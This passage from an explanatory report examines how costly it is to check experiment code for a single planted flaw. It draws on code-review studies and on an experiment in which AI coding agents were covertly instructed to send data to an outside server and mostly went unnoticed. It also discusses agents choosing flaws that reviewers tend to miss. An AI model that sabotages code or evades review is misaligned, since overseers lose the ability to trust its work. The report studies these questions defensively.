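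SRFT scores 55.9 on these tests, 7.6 points above the baseline with the weaker settings and 2.1 points above the baseline with the better ones. Fu and colleagues reported 49.7 for their baseline, so the published lead was 6.2 points. The main claim in *SRFT* is unaffected because it concerns a 9.0% gain over methods that use RL without fine-tuning first.

This choice is harder to call wrong than the DeepSpeed code, which computed four gradients and used one, plainly not what its programmers intended. A reviewer who reads the code here will find no faulty line, because a learning rate of 0.000005 works as it is supposed to. No rule makes 0.00005 the correct value. The best setting depends on the model, the data and the length of training, and people usually find it by trying several. Fu and colleagues also stated their settings in the paper.

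The fault, if there is one, is that the team put more effort into tuning its own method than the baseline. If a team tries 30 settings for its own method and one for the baseline, part of the gain comes from the 29 extra attempts. A reviewer can ask how the team chose the settings for each method and check whether other papers got better results from the same baseline. In SRFT's case, better settings for the same model and data were available in papers on competing methods. But a team can honestly reply that it didn't know about them or had no computing time left for more runs.

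The choice of baseline can matter more than the baseline's settings. *AutoTuneBench* (2026), which concerns AI agents that speed up software for running language models, gives the example of a kernel, a small program that runs on a graphics processor. The agent's best kernel was correctly measured as 10.6 times as fast as the naive version in the starting file, but also as only 2.03 times as fast as the sensible baseline that the search had improved on.

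Stronger versions of simple methods keep catching up with newer ones. Recent papers proposed using RL to train a model to predict the next chunk of a text, and mostly compared this with conventional SFT. According to *Is Next-Chunk Reasoning RL Really Better than SFT?*, SFT on a mixture of reasoning data is more accurate than the RL method and takes less compute.

### How common weak baselines are

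*Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning* (McGreivy and Hakim, 2024) is one of the most thorough surveys of the problem. It reviews papers that use machine learning to solve the equations of fluid flow. Engineers already have standard programs for these equations, so the main attraction of machine learning is speed. Of the 82 papers in the review that compared the speed of the two approaches, 76 claimed that machine learning was faster.

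They checked each of the 76 against two rules. The first is to compare methods at equal accuracy or equal running time. Suppose a standard program takes 100 seconds to get an answer with an error of 0.1%, or 1 second to get one with an error of 2%. A neural network that takes 2 seconds and has an error of 2% is 50 times faster than the 100-second run, but the fair comparison is with the 1-second run, which has the same error and takes half as long as the network. The second rule is to compare against an efficient standard method, since some standard methods are orders of magnitude slower than the best available.

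Of the 76 papers, 60 (79%) broke at least one rule, 2 were doubtful and 14 had strong baselines. The papers with strong baselines tended to claim smaller improvements.

McGreivy and Hakim also repeated ten of the comparisons with better baselines, and in seven the standard method beat the neural network. The most cited paper had claimed a speed-up of up to 1,000 times, which fell to 7 times. The second most cited had reported a method 24 times faster than the standard one, but it was actually 10 times slower.

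McGreivy and Hakim mostly picked highly cited papers on simple problems for their ten reruns, so the reruns are not a random sample. The 79% depends partly on their judgement of which standard methods are efficient, though they gave papers the benefit of the doubt when they were unsure. The survey covers one field up to April 2023, and speed comparisons have a specific problem, which is that a method can gain speed by giving up accuracy. The percentage can't simply be applied to language models.

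*A Living Leaderboard for Graph Machine Learning* (Ritzert, 2026) used language models to extract 27,723 results from 885 papers on graph learning, where models make predictions about networks such as molecules or social connections. In 67.1% of the papers it analysed, at least one result was significantly worse than a score that another paper had already published for the same method.

That percentage probably overstates the problem. The average paper contributes 31 results, and a few will look significantly worse by chance. With a two-sided test at the 5% level, a paper with 20 sound baselines would have about a 40% chance of at least one such result. Ritzert did not correct for this. He also compared each result with the best score on record and counted any difference as significant when neither paper gave a standard deviation. Some of the scores may come from incompatible test procedures.

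His measure of severity is more informative. In 38.5% of cases, the better score would have closed at least half of the gap between the baseline and the best known method. The problem was less common on a group of data sets whose maintainers keep a public table of the best results, which suggests that some researchers don't know how well the old methods can do.

*Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) describes how Chandak and colleagues (2025) tried to replicate seven papers claiming that RL improves language models' reasoning. They could not reproduce the improvements, because the papers had reported much lower scores for the models before RL than others had.

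When nearly every paper reports that its new method won, each report is little evidence that the method is better. *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (2026) reviews research on SMOTE, which balances a data set by creating artificial examples of the rarer class. Of 69 studies that proposed a new method, 68 reported that their method was the best overall. A method that led in one study always ranked below the new proposal in later studies that included it. The only study that found no advantage over simple baselines was also the only one that had registered its plan in advance.

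### Honest errors and one-sided attention

All of these errors were honest. DeepSpeed's programmers broke gradient accumulation while trying to fix it, and OpenRLHF's averaging code had been correct in its original setting. The mixed-policy papers used popular libraries in the ordinary way. McGreivy and Hakim attribute the weak baselines in their field to researchers having good intentions but bad incentives, and to the difficulty of knowing which standard method is best for a given equation.

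Honest errors can still mostly favour the new method, because researchers look for bugs that delay their paper and have little reason to look for bugs that weaken the baseline.

McGreivy and Hakim found a similar pattern in what researchers choose to report. They compared the 76 papers with 60 others that used a type of neural network widely known to be slower than standard methods. The abstract mentioned the comparison of speed or computation required in 80% of the 76 papers, but in only 8% of the 60 others. Only 12% of those 60 reported it anywhere in the paper.

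## Why checking for one hidden flaw can cost as much as writing the code

A team that knows it has looked harder for some bugs than for others can ask someone to read all of its code, including the baseline's, with equal care. This works fairly well against honest mistakes, because new code usually contains many of them and a reader who misses some will still find others. But a saboteur needs only one flaw, and it may take a team more hours to read a program closely enough to be confident that the flaw isn't there than it took to write the program.

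### The chance of finding a single flaw

Suppose a reviewer reads a fraction $f$ of the code and has a probability $d$ of recognising a flaw that lies in that part. If the flaw could equally well be anywhere, the chance of finding it is

$$P = f \times d$$

Say the film-review team's program has 2,000 lines. A reviewer reads 200 of them, picked at random, and recognises half of the flaws in what they read. Then $f$ is 0.1, $d$ is 0.5, and the chance of finding a single planted flaw is 5%.

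The same sample is much more useful for scattered mistakes. If the program contains 60 of them, the reviewer will on average read 6 and recognise 3. A reviewer who knows that they catch about half can then estimate the total at 60. The chance of missing all of $k$ scattered flaws is $(1 - fd)^k$, which is about 5% for $k = 60$, so a reviewer who finds nothing can be fairly sure that the program has fewer than 60 mistakes. But for a single flaw ($k = 1$), the chance of missing it is 95%. A team that put the probability of sabotage at 10% before the reading should still put it at about 9.5% if the reviewer finds nothing.

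Reviewers can improve their chance of finding the flaw by reading the riskiest tenth of the code instead of a random tenth. This helps less against someone who knows the project and can guess which parts reviewers will read. Reading all the code raises $f$ to 1, so the chance of finding the flaw is $d$. To raise it further, the team has to read more carefully or read again.

### What repeated readings cost

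If each full reading catches the flaw with probability $d$, and the readings are independent, the chance that at least one of $n$ readings catches it is

$$P_n = 1 - (1 - d)^n$$

If each independent reading has a 50% chance of finding the flaw ($d = 0.5$), the chance of finding it is 50%, 75%, 87.5%, 93.8% and 96.9% after one to five readings. The team therefore needs five readings to pass 95%. If one reading takes a fifth as much work as writing the code, five take as much work as writing it.

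The team needs all five readings if the code is clean, but only about two on average if the flaw exists and the team stops as soon as somebody spots it.

The next table varies both assumptions. The costs are multiples of the cost of writing the code.

| Chance that one reading catches the flaw | Readings needed to pass 95% | Total cost if a reading costs 5% of the writing | 20% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
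| 10% | 29 | 1.45 | 5.8 | 14.5 |
| 30% | 9 | 0.45 | 1.8 | 4.5 |
| 50% | 5 | 0.25 | 1.0 | 2.5 |
| 70% | 3 | 0.15 | 0.6 | 1.5 |
| 90% | 2 | 0.10 | 0.4 | 1.0 |

Checking code for a hidden flaw can take a tenth as much effort as writing it, or more than ten times as much, depending on two numbers that most teams have never measured.

The assumption of independence is optimistic too. It means that a flaw one reader has missed is no harder than usual for the next reader to catch, but readers with the same training tend to miss the same things. Suppose that nobody on the team can recognise 20% of possible flaws, and that each reading has a 62.5% chance of catching any of the others. A single reading still catches half of all flaws, but five readings catch only 79%. No number of readings can catch more than 80%, so the team can't reach 95%. In the extreme case, where every reader can recognise only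 the same half of the flaws, a second reading adds nothing.

In one real case, critics and developers both missed the leak in the civil-war research. A saboteur who knows the reviewers can make this problem worse by choosing a flaw from the 20% they miss instead of an average one. A team gets more from a second reader with a different background, such as one who knows the subject when the first knows the software library.

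AI-safety researchers face the same trade-off in control experiments, where they have to use a limited amount of trusted checking to catch deliberately backdoored solutions to programming problems.

### How fast people can read code

Data from industry suggest that reading code carefully takes more than a fifth of the effort of writing it. Nichols (2020), in *The Cost and Benefits of Static Analysis During Development*, analysed 35 projects at three organisations whose developers logged their hours and defects as they worked. The table shows two of the organisations, one that builds avionics software and one that builds business tools for sales and marketing.

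| | Avionics | Business tools |
|---|---|---|
| Writing code, lines per hour | 106 | 96 |
| Inspection by colleagues, lines per hour | 214 | 64 |
| Share of defects that the inspection caught | 68% | 63–65% |
| Cost of one inspection, relative to coding | 0.5 | 1.5 |

Three independent inspections at these detection rates would catch about 95% to 97% of flaws. They would take 1.5 times as much effort as the coding at the avionics organisation and 4.5 times as much at the other organisation. If detailed design counts as part of writing the program, the multiples fall to about 0.9 and 2.4. Nichols measured speed by total effort, so these figures probably include every inspector's hours, and the detection rates are probably for a group rather than a single reader.

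The detection rates are probably too high for silent errors. The records include only defects that somebody eventually found, in the inspection or later, so flaws that everybody missed don't lower the rate. A planted flaw would also be surrounded by honest mistakes. According to the logs, developers introduced about 20 defects per thousand lines of code at the avionics organisation and about 35 at the other.

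Kemerer and Paulk (2009), in *The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality*, studied two sets of programs, one of 371 and one of 246, whose developers had followed a strict personal routine that included reviewing their own code. Those who read at the recommended speed of 200 lines an hour or less found more than half of the defects. That is close to the 50% in the example above, but the time needed is different. For a developer who writes about 100 lines an hour, reading the code at 200 lines an hour takes half as long as writing it, and five readings take 2.5 times as long.

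The same developer would have to read 500 lines an hour to get through the code in a fifth of the time it took to write. Inspectors sometimes read that fast. *Inspection and Test Process Integration Based on Explicit Test Prioritization Strategies* (2013) reports a rate of about 630 lines an hour, which it describes as high compared with the recommendations but consistent with industry experience. That figure includes blank lines and comments, and checklists directed the inspectors to certain parts of the code.

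But people who read code faster find fewer errors. *Recommended Practices for Spreadsheet Testing* (2007) collects several older measurements. In one, by Russell, inspectors found errors in 3.7% of lines when they read 150 lines an hour, 1.5% at 450 and 0.8% at 750. In another, by Basili and Perricone, the share fell from 1.6% at 50 lines an hour to 0.6% at 200.

By Russell's figures, reviewers find between 5.5 and 7 errors per hour of reading at all three speeds. Someone who wants to remove as many honest mistakes as possible in a fixed time therefore loses little by reading fast. But fast reading saves no time in a search for a single flaw. If the slowest reading catches the flaw half the time, the fastest would catch it about 11% of the time. The team would need 27 fast readings instead of 5 slow ones for about the same chance of finding it, and the fast readings would take slightly more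 hours in total.

These measurements compare inspections of different programs, so they may partly reflect inspectors slowing down where they keep finding errors. Kemerer and Paulk found that speed still made a significant difference after accounting for the developers' ability and other features of the process.

There is less evidence on how much extra readings add. *Sarbanes-Oxley* (2008), a paper about errors in company spreadsheets, estimates that even several rounds of code inspection find only about 90% of errors. Shared blind spots would produce such a ceiling, but the estimate is rough and combines error rates from different studies. The same paper mentions an analysis by Weller of more than 6,000 inspections, in which teams of four found 29% to 108% more errors than teams of three. If all readers are independent and equally good, a fourth can increase the number of errors found by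 at most a third, so most of that range must have another explanation. Perhaps the larger teams prepared better, or managers gave them the worst code.

Reading code takes time partly because the reader has to work out what it does. *Measuring program comprehension*, by Xia, Bao and colleagues, cites earlier studies in which developers spent as much as half of their time doing this. The person who wrote a program already understands it, but every new reader has to start again. A team can save money by having one person read the code five times instead of having five people read it once, because only one person has to learn the code, but that person will probably miss the same flaw each time.

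In *Understanding Large-Scale Software Systems*, Levy and Feitelson draw on interviews with experienced developers to argue that understanding a whole system is a different activity from understanding a piece of code. The leakage cases support this. Filling in missing values and splitting the data are both sound operations, and only a reader who knows how they interact can see that they are in the wrong order. Lines-per-hour measurements include little of this work, so they may make experiment code look quicker to check than it is.

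### Review when AI writes the code

These comparisons assume that people write the code. An AI agent can produce the film-review team's 2,000 lines in minutes, while one careful reading at 200 lines an hour takes a person ten hours. Checking by hand then takes many times as long as writing, however likely the reader is to find the flaw.

Most companies no longer hold formal inspections. A developer instead submits a proposed change, called a pull request, and a colleague approves it or asks for revisions. *The End of Code Review* (2026) traces inspection back to a 1976 paper by Fagan at IBM, whose procedure took up to 3% of a project's total effort, and summarises later research on pull-request review. Reviewers mostly comment on style, small improvements and the purpose of the change. A study at Microsoft concluded that reviews "do not find bugs", meaning deep logic errors, and are mainly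 valuable for spreading knowledge and keeping code easy to maintain. *The End of Code Review* concludes that AI agents should replace human inspectors, but this would be a good solution only if the agents catch the flaws that people miss.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at one mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer asked developers to use AI to double the number of pull requests that each of them merged into the company's code. By April 2026, the company was labelling about 90% of its pull requests as AI-written, and active developers were opening 44.3 each, 2.09 times as many as in early 2025. The paper attributes a smaller increase, of about 1.5 times, to AI. This estimate comes from comparing each developer with colleagues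 in the same month, but it is uncertain because developers chose for themselves when to start using the tools.

The company's pull requests rose to 3.1 times the earlier number, while the number of human reviewers rose to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as much to review. The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share in which a reviewer wrote a comment fell from about 39% to 21%. The typical pull request also grew from 35 changed lines to 61. Automated reviewers took on more of the work, and their share rose from about 19% to 84%.

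The formula gives a rough estimate of how this affects human detection. If a person who reviews a change catches a given flaw half the time, the overall chance that a person catches it falls from about 45% to 34%. If only reviewers who write comments read closely enough to catch flaws, the overall chance falls from about 20% to 11%. The 50% is an assumption, since He and colleagues did not measure how many flaws reviewers caught. Someone who approves a change without comment may also have read every line.

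The company's own quality metrics hardly changed. He et al. describe the merge rate as essentially flat, although it fell from 91% to 85%, so the share of pull requests that were never merged rose from 9% to 15%. The share that undid an earlier change (reverts) declined slightly. In the two weeks after merging an AI-written change, developers opened bug fixes no more often than new features in the same repository.

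This is reasonable evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, which is how He and colleagues interpret it, but it is almost no evidence about silent errors, because developers revert a change when somebody notices that it has broken something. If the company had merged a hundred changes that produced slightly wrong numbers and no complaints, its revert rate would be the same. The share of reverts also falls when developers open more pull requests of other kinds, and the company may have used its AI label more often for safer changes. He and colleagues acknowledge that their measures miss defects, incidents and code that is hard to maintain.

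The company sells customer-support software, and its customers will complain about at least some of the bugs. Experiment code rarely has users who would do this, so flat revert rates would be even less reassuring in a research lab.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) looks at organisations closer to AI research, covering 1,278 code repositories from 179 AI developers and 857 AI-related repositories from 45 larger organisations. People other than the author formally reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no sign of AI, a rate that held steady from early 2024. The rate for AI-written pull requests was typically 8.1 percentage points lower, but this gap disappears after weighting by contributor, so it may be due more to which contributors use AI than to how reviewers treat AI-written code. The rate was below 30% for "fleet operators", apparently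 people who run many AI agents at once, but colleagues had reviewed only about half of these people's pull requests even before such agents were in use. Meanwhile, the number of review comments per thousand lines fell for every kind of pull request.

In popular open-source projects, agents' work gets even less review. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found no recorded review for 61% of 33,596 pull requests by AI agents, and agents wrote 72% of the comments on the rest. Some maintainers may have read the code without recording a review. Research groups often have no formal review process. *A Roadmap on Modern Code Review* (2024), a survey of the field, describes research software teams as short-staffed and reliant on informal procedures.

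### Is checking easier than writing?

Many people in AI safety believe that checking work is generally easier than producing it, and some plans for handing safety research over to AI depend on this. Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, made the argument in *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach* in December 2022. People can tell who is winning a football match they could never play in, and can compare smartphones they could never build. Most computer scientists also believe that some mathematical problems have solutions that are quick to check but slow to find.

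Leike's example closest to research is peer review at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. He estimates that a paper takes more than 1,000 hours to write and about 12 to review. Yet in an experiment with duplicate reviews, committees agreed 77% of the time on whether to accept a paper.

This is weak evidence about hidden flaws. Two committees that each accepted a random quarter of the papers would agree on 62.5% of them on average. Real committees can also agree on a paper and both miss an error in its code, which they may never have opened. All four of the faulty civil-war papers had passed peer review at leading journals.

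Wei notes in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* that a team of engineers needs years to write the code behind a website like Instagram, but anyone can quickly check that the site works. That check is quick because a broken website looks different from a working one, but an experiment with a hidden bug can produce a wrong score that looks just like a right one.

John Wentworth, another AI alignment researcher, argues in *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* that people think checking is easier than generating because they generalize from problems that are easy to check. His counterexample is checking whether a program ever stops. Writing a program that stops is easy, but mathematicians have proved that no procedure can determine for every program whether it stops.

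In the comments on the post, a critic objects that reviewers don't have to judge every possible program, because they can send back anything they can't follow and ask for a simpler version. That is good practice and removes many difficult cases, but it doesn't catch code that a reviewer wrongly believes they have understood, which is what an opponent would look for.

The two sides partly have different tasks in mind. Someone who has found a flaw in a program only has to point to the line and explain what it does wrong, and others can often confirm this in minutes. For example, once Limozin had found the DeepSpeed bug, anyone who knew the library could see why his fix was needed. Showing that a program has no flaw is harder because it means ruling out every line.

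Leike, a leading advocate of the opposite principle, accepts much of this. In a talk called *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* (2023), he says that people would find it very difficult to evaluate an entire codebase by an AI because it might contain many subtle bugs, but that confirming a bug is much easier once somebody has pointed it out. *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* also makes an exception for work designed to deceive. Leike writes there that if reviewers can't safely run code before checking it, rewriting it from scratch could be easier than finding a hidden flaw, which is the same conclusion as in the cost calculation.

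In a later interview with 80,000 Hours, he still held that evaluation is easier than generation for many tasks, including alignment research. He hopes that AI assistants will point out possible flaws for people to confirm. A commenter under Wentworth's post identifies the weak point in this plan. The team can fix every flaw the assistant reports, but it still has to decide what to conclude when the assistant reports nothing. That depends on the assistant's $d$ and on whether the assistant shares blind spots with the people or with the AI that wrote the code.

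The two sides also disagree about how much certainty a team needs. Wentworth's critic argues that it is enough for cheating to carry a meaningful risk of discovery, as with fraud. Suppose an AI agent plants a flaw in each of ten experiments and reviewers catch each one half the time. They have a 99.9% chance of catching at least one, and the team can then distrust the agent's other work. This argument is strong against a saboteur who has to act repeatedly, but it doesn't help if a single false result does the damage, such as the result of a safety test that a company relies on when it decides to release a model.

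In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), Wentworth adds that people who delegate work often don't know what to look for. He contrasts his view with that of the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who expects delegation to work much better. One example in the comments is a contractor who delivers a large piece of code. The customer could use formal verification, in which software proves that a program meets a precise specification, but writing that specification can take as much work as writing the code. Other commenters reply that a buyer can benefit from a product without finding all its faults. That is true of a refrigerator with a poor shelf, but an experiment with one serious fault can be worse than no experiment, because the team will act on the result.

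Experiment code contains both kinds of problem. Leike's principle applies to the parts whose correct behaviour someone can state in advance, such as the film-review team's data loader. Testing these parts takes minutes, even if writing them took days.

Wentworth's objection applies to the parts that depend on judgement. A reviewer needs nearly as much expertise as the experiment's designer to decide whether a feature is legitimate or a baseline had a fair learning rate. The objection also applies to the final score, since nobody knows in advance what it should be.

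### What makes checking cheaper

A team can cut review time by giving reviewers less to read. If a researcher changes 100 lines of a 2,000-line program that the team has already checked, five careful readings of the change take two and a half hours, compared with fifty hours for the whole program. Reviewers may also catch more errors in smaller units. *Recommended Practices for Spreadsheet Testing* cites a report by Barnard and Price that inspectors found 72% more errors when modules were smaller. Reviewing only the change saves less time when its effect depends on code elsewhere. For example, if a researcher moves one line that fills in missing values, the reviewer has to know where the program splits the data to check the move.

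Automatic tools take little effort to use where they apply. Static analysis tools search code for known patterns of error without running it. Nichols found that they removed defects at a higher rate than the alternatives and reduced total development effort. At the avionics organisation, developers reviewed their own code at 709 lines an hour and removed 14% of the defects at that stage, all with the tool's help. These tools can't detect that a learning rate is unfair to the baseline or that a column contains the answer. *A Roadmap on Modern Code Review* reports that formal verification tools make review significantly more effective. However, they need a specification, which is easier to write for an averaging function than for a whole experiment.

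Tests and trusted components save time because a team can reuse them. If someone spends ten hours writing a test for overlap between training and test data, and the team runs it in 50 experiments, that is 12 minutes of work per experiment. Reusing code also reduces the time spent reading it. Suppose that all 50 of the film-review team's experiments share 1,800 of their 2,000 lines. Reading the shared lines five times takes 45 hours, or 54 minutes per experiment, and reading the 200 new lines five times takes 5 hours. Each experiment then needs about 6 hours of reading instead of 50.

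In this example, checking still takes 2.5 times as long as writing, because sharing code reduces the time needed for both. But checking takes up a smaller share of the time spent on the whole experiment, and that share determines whether a team can fit it in. Six hours is a small part of a project that takes weeks, but it would be a large part if an AI agent designed and ran 50 small experiments a day.

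Sharing also spreads any flaw that the readers miss, as happened with the DeepSpeed bug.

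## How often human reviewers catch planted flaws

The effort needed for checking depends heavily on $d$, the chance that a reader recognises a flaw in the code they read. Most of the examples so far use 50%. Researchers can measure detection by planting known flaws in code, giving it to reviewers and counting how many they find. In the experiments described here, reviewers caught between 3% and 68% of the flaws. Their years of experience made little difference. Looking for that kind of flaw and having seen one like it before mattered much more.

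### Seeding errors

Software engineers call this method error seeding. Someone adds errors to a program, keeps a list of them and passes the program to reviewers who haven't seen the list. If the program contains $s$ seeded errors, and the reviewers find $x$ of them along with $n$ original errors, the estimated number of original errors is

$$N = \frac{n \times s}{x}$$

Suppose a colleague plants 20 errors in the film-review program. The reviewers find 12 of them (60%), along with 6 of the team's own errors. If they catch both kinds at the same rate, the team made about 6 / 0.6 = 10 errors, and about 4 remain.

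This estimate is rough because it is based on only 20 seeded errors. The 95% confidence interval for the detection rate runs from about 39% to 78%, so the number of original errors could be between 8 and 16. *Capture-Recapture Sampling for Estimating Software Error Content* (Duran and Wiorkowski, 1981) shows how to calculate proper confidence limits for the method, which it attributes to Mills.

A team can get a similar estimate without seeding anything if two people review the code separately. Suppose one finds 10 errors and the other finds 8, with 5 in common. The second reviewer found half of the first reviewer's errors, so the second reviewer's 8 are probably about half of all the errors, which puts the total at about 16. Together they have found 13, so about 3 remain. Biologists developed this technique to count animals. *A Comprehensive Evaluation* (Briand, El-Emam and colleagues, 2001)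 discusses its use in deciding whether an inspection can stop. The estimate is too low when there are errors that neither reviewer can recognise, because those errors never appear on either list.

The estimate of $N$ is useless for a single planted flaw, because if the reviewers miss it and find no other original errors, $n$ is 0 and the formula gives 0. The detection rate is more informative. If the planted flaw resembles the seeded errors, one review has a 40% chance of missing it. A team that put the probability of sabotage at 10% could lower it to about 4% after a review that found no sabotage.

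GeeksforGeeks' *Mills’ Error Seeding Model* states that error seeding works only if reviewers are equally likely to detect seeded and original errors. Equal detection is doubtful even for honest mistakes, since the errors that are easiest to invent, such as a wrong sign, may also be the easiest to spot. It is much more doubtful for sabotage, because a saboteur can choose a flaw that is hard to spot.

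Suppose the reviewers catch 60% of wrong signs and misspelled settings, but only 10% of leaks caused by two steps in the wrong order. If the colleague seeded only sign and setting errors and the saboteur planted a leak, the team will think the probability of sabotage has fallen to 4% when it should still be about 9%. The colleague can also seed leaks next time, but can't seed kinds of flaws they haven't thought of.

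### A familiar flaw and an unfamiliar one

Several experiments have measured how well reviewers find security vulnerabilities, errors that an attacker can exploit. In *Why Don’t Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, Braz, Fregnan and colleagues had 146 people, most of them software professionals, review about 140 lines of code for managing employees' vacations. The instructions didn't mention security.

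Eighty of the reviewers got code with an SQL injection vulnerability, a standard textbook flaw. The program pasted a user's text straight into a database command, so a user could type something that changed the command. The other 66 got code that calculated the price of extra vacation days without checking that the number of days was positive. An employee who entered minus five days would receive money instead of paying it.

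Both flaws come from a failure to check input, but 65% of reviewers found the SQL injection and only 21% found the missing check. (The paper's text gives 18%, but its own counts are 14 out of 66.)

The vacation flaw is more like a silent error in an experiment. The program runs and returns a number, and no line matches a well-known bad pattern. To find the flaw, a reviewer has to think of an input that nobody mentioned and work out what the code would do with it.

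Braz and colleagues then told the reviewers that the code contained a vulnerability, without saying what kind, and asked those who had missed it to look again.

| | SQL injection | Missing check |
|---|---|---|
| Found it in the first review | 65% | 21% |
| Found it after the warning | 16% | 11% |
| Never found it | 19% | 68% |

The people in the middle row could recognise the flaw but were probably not looking for it. Many of those in the bottom row could not recognise it even when they knew there was a flaw.

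The division is not exact, though. No group reread the code without a warning, so a second reading alone may account for part of the gain. Also, reviewers who never found the missing check blamed lack of attention (ten mentions) and a focus on other aspects of the code (nine) more often than lack of knowledge or experience (six). Another eight had found a different bug and thought it was the vulnerability.

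That bug was an ordinary programming error that Braz and colleagues had planted in both versions to check whether participants were taking the task seriously. In the first review, 52% of participants found it, close to the 50% in the earlier examples. Nobody who had missed it found it after the warning, which suggests that the warning made people look for security problems but did not make them read more carefully in general.

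Years of professional experience did not predict who found the vulnerability. People who frequently reviewed code were more likely to find it, as were those who said they thought about vulnerabilities when writing their own code.

### Telling reviewers what to look for

*Less is More* (Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues, 2022) tested the effect of instructions by randomly assigning 150 people to four groups. Everyone reviewed the same 160 lines of code that registered website users. The code had two vulnerabilities. It could write a user's password and email address to an error log, and it protected stored passwords with MD5, an outdated method that attackers can break.

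| Instructions | Reviewers | Found the log problem | Found the MD5 problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review the code | 33 | 3% | 21% |
| Look for security problems | 41 | 46% | 61% |
| The same, with a 22-item checklist | 35 | 46% | 57% |
| The same, with a 7-item checklist for this code | 41 | 46% | 68% |

(The paper prints 61% for the last figure, but its counts are 28 out of 41.)

A short instruction to look for security problems raised the chance that a reviewer would find a vulnerability from 12% to 54%, or about 4.5 times, for both vulnerabilities combined. The paper's summary describes instructed reviewers as eight times more likely to find one, but that figure is a ratio of odds, not of probabilities.

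These figures allow a rough estimate of how often people missed the problems because they didn't look. If the instruction made everyone look, someone who looks has a 46% chance of recognising the log problem and a 61% chance of recognising the MD5 problem. The uninstructed group's results would then mean that only about 7% looked for the log problem and 35% for the MD5 problem.

The reviewers' own explanations fit this fairly well. Uninstructed reviewers who missed the log problem mostly said that they were focusing on other things or overlooked the code. Instructed reviewers who missed the MD5 problem mostly said that they lacked the knowledge or experience. The only uninstructed reviewer who found the log problem worked at a bank that emailed its staff warnings about this kind of mistake.

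Reviewers at work probably behave more like the uninstructed group. Braz and Bacchelli (2022) interviewed 10 professional developers and surveyed 182 practitioners, and found that most did not immediately mention security when asked what they focus on in a review.

The checklists had no measurable effect beyond that of the instruction, even though both included items that pointed to the two vulnerabilities. A checklist mainly tells people where to look, and the instruction may already have done enough of that. The groups also had only about 40 people each, so the experiment had a less than even chance of detecting a real gain of 20 percentage points.

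Reviewers miss some vulnerabilities even when they know to look for them. When researchers hired 30 developers to review a small web application with seven known vulnerabilities, nobody found all seven, and more experienced developers were not necessarily better at finding them. Developers who reported more real vulnerabilities also tended to report more false ones. A high detection rate can therefore partly reflect a willingness to report anything suspicious, and the false alarms take time to check.

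None of these studies used experiment code. The instruction to look for security problems also narrows the search to a type of flaw that many developers know something about. A much broader instruction to look for anything that could make a result wrong might help less.

### Approving code from an AI agent

The participants in these studies only had to review, while a developer working with an AI agent is usually trying to build something and approves the agent's changes along the way.

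The newsletter article *How well can developers detect sabotage from an AI coding agent?*, from Research-Driven Engineering Leadership, describes a Northeastern University experiment in which 107 developers each spent five hours building an online shop with one of four AI agents. The agents had a hidden instruction to send fictitious personal data to an outside server. Most of the developers (86%) reported a security-related background, and 70% had more than three years of coding experience.

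Most developers had no help in spotting the sabotage, and 83 of their 88 sessions ended with the harmful code in the project, so they stopped it in at most 6% of sessions. In the other 19 sessions, a second AI model monitored the agent and showed the developer security warnings. It flagged 16 of the 19 attempts, but 9 of the 16 developers who saw a correct warning merged the code anyway. The other 7 (44%) did not merge it, though with so few people the true rate could be anywhere from about 23% to 67%.

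According to the newsletter, the main cause was that developers did not look at the code. Six of the nine who ignored a correct warning had barely reviewed it, and one participant said, "I'm always used to clicking approve directly." Some developers questioned the agent about suspicious code but accepted its explanation, and asking the code's author is a weak check when that author is under suspicion.

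Participants' average trust in coding agents rose from 3.52 to 3.71 on a five-point scale during the session, then fell to 2.98 after the researchers revealed the sabotage. Participants had been judging the agent by whether its code passed the tests. Those who caught the sabotage had started with less trust than those who missed it (3.18 against 3.56), but only 11 people caught it.

The 6% shows how little protection an approval step gives when people approve out of habit. It is not a detection rate for careful reading, because many of these developers did not read the code carefully.

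It is also uncertain how well the figure applies to research. The developers were building an online shop, and the harm was data theft. Anyone who reads code that sends customers' data to an unknown server has reason to be suspicious. Flaws in experiment code would be harder to catch if they looked like ordinary choices, such as an unsuitable learning rate, since every training program has a learning rate. On the other hand, a researcher whose own paper depends on the result may read the code more carefully than a participant building a shop for a study. The experiment also tested only one kind of attack and one simple monitor, according to the newsletter.

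The researchers had to instruct the coding agents to sabotage projects, and two of the four models refused when the request was explicit, so the experiment also isn't evidence that agents do this on their own initiative.

Code review may be getting more superficial for reasons largely unrelated to AI agents. *Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?* (Awan, 2026) followed 669 developers before and after they began working with agents and compared them with 228 developers whose projects had no agent activity. Reviews became faster, less detailed and more permissive in both groups, which Awan attributes to wider trends in software development. The developers who worked with agents also began testing their code somewhat more.

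### Getting reviewers to look

The two kinds of failure correspond to the two factors in the formula for a single flaw, $P = f \times d$. $f$ is low if reviewers don't look for the flaw, and $d$ is low if they look but can't recognise it. A reviewer who has the faulty line on the screen but checks only the variable names also counts as not looking for the flaw.

Getting reviewers to look for flaws takes relatively little effort. A team can tell them what kind of flaw to search for, as in the 2022 experiment, or give the review to someone who isn't trying to finish the program. Research-Driven Engineering Leadership recommends a short list of changes that always need a person's explicit approval, such as new connections to outside servers and edits to payment code, because engineers who are asked to read everything carefully will read nothing. For experiment code, the list might include the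 lines that split the data, calculate the score and set the baseline's learning rate, and any data file that comes from elsewhere. Such a list addresses inattention but doesn't protect against flaws in parts of the program it leaves out.

Warnings would probably work better if people couldn't dismiss them with one click. In the Northeastern experiment, 70% of participants wanted the monitor to propose a fix and wait for approval, 19% wanted it to remove the harmful code and tell them afterwards, and 9% preferred a warning alone. The newsletter has no evidence on whether either alternative would have stopped more of the sabotage.

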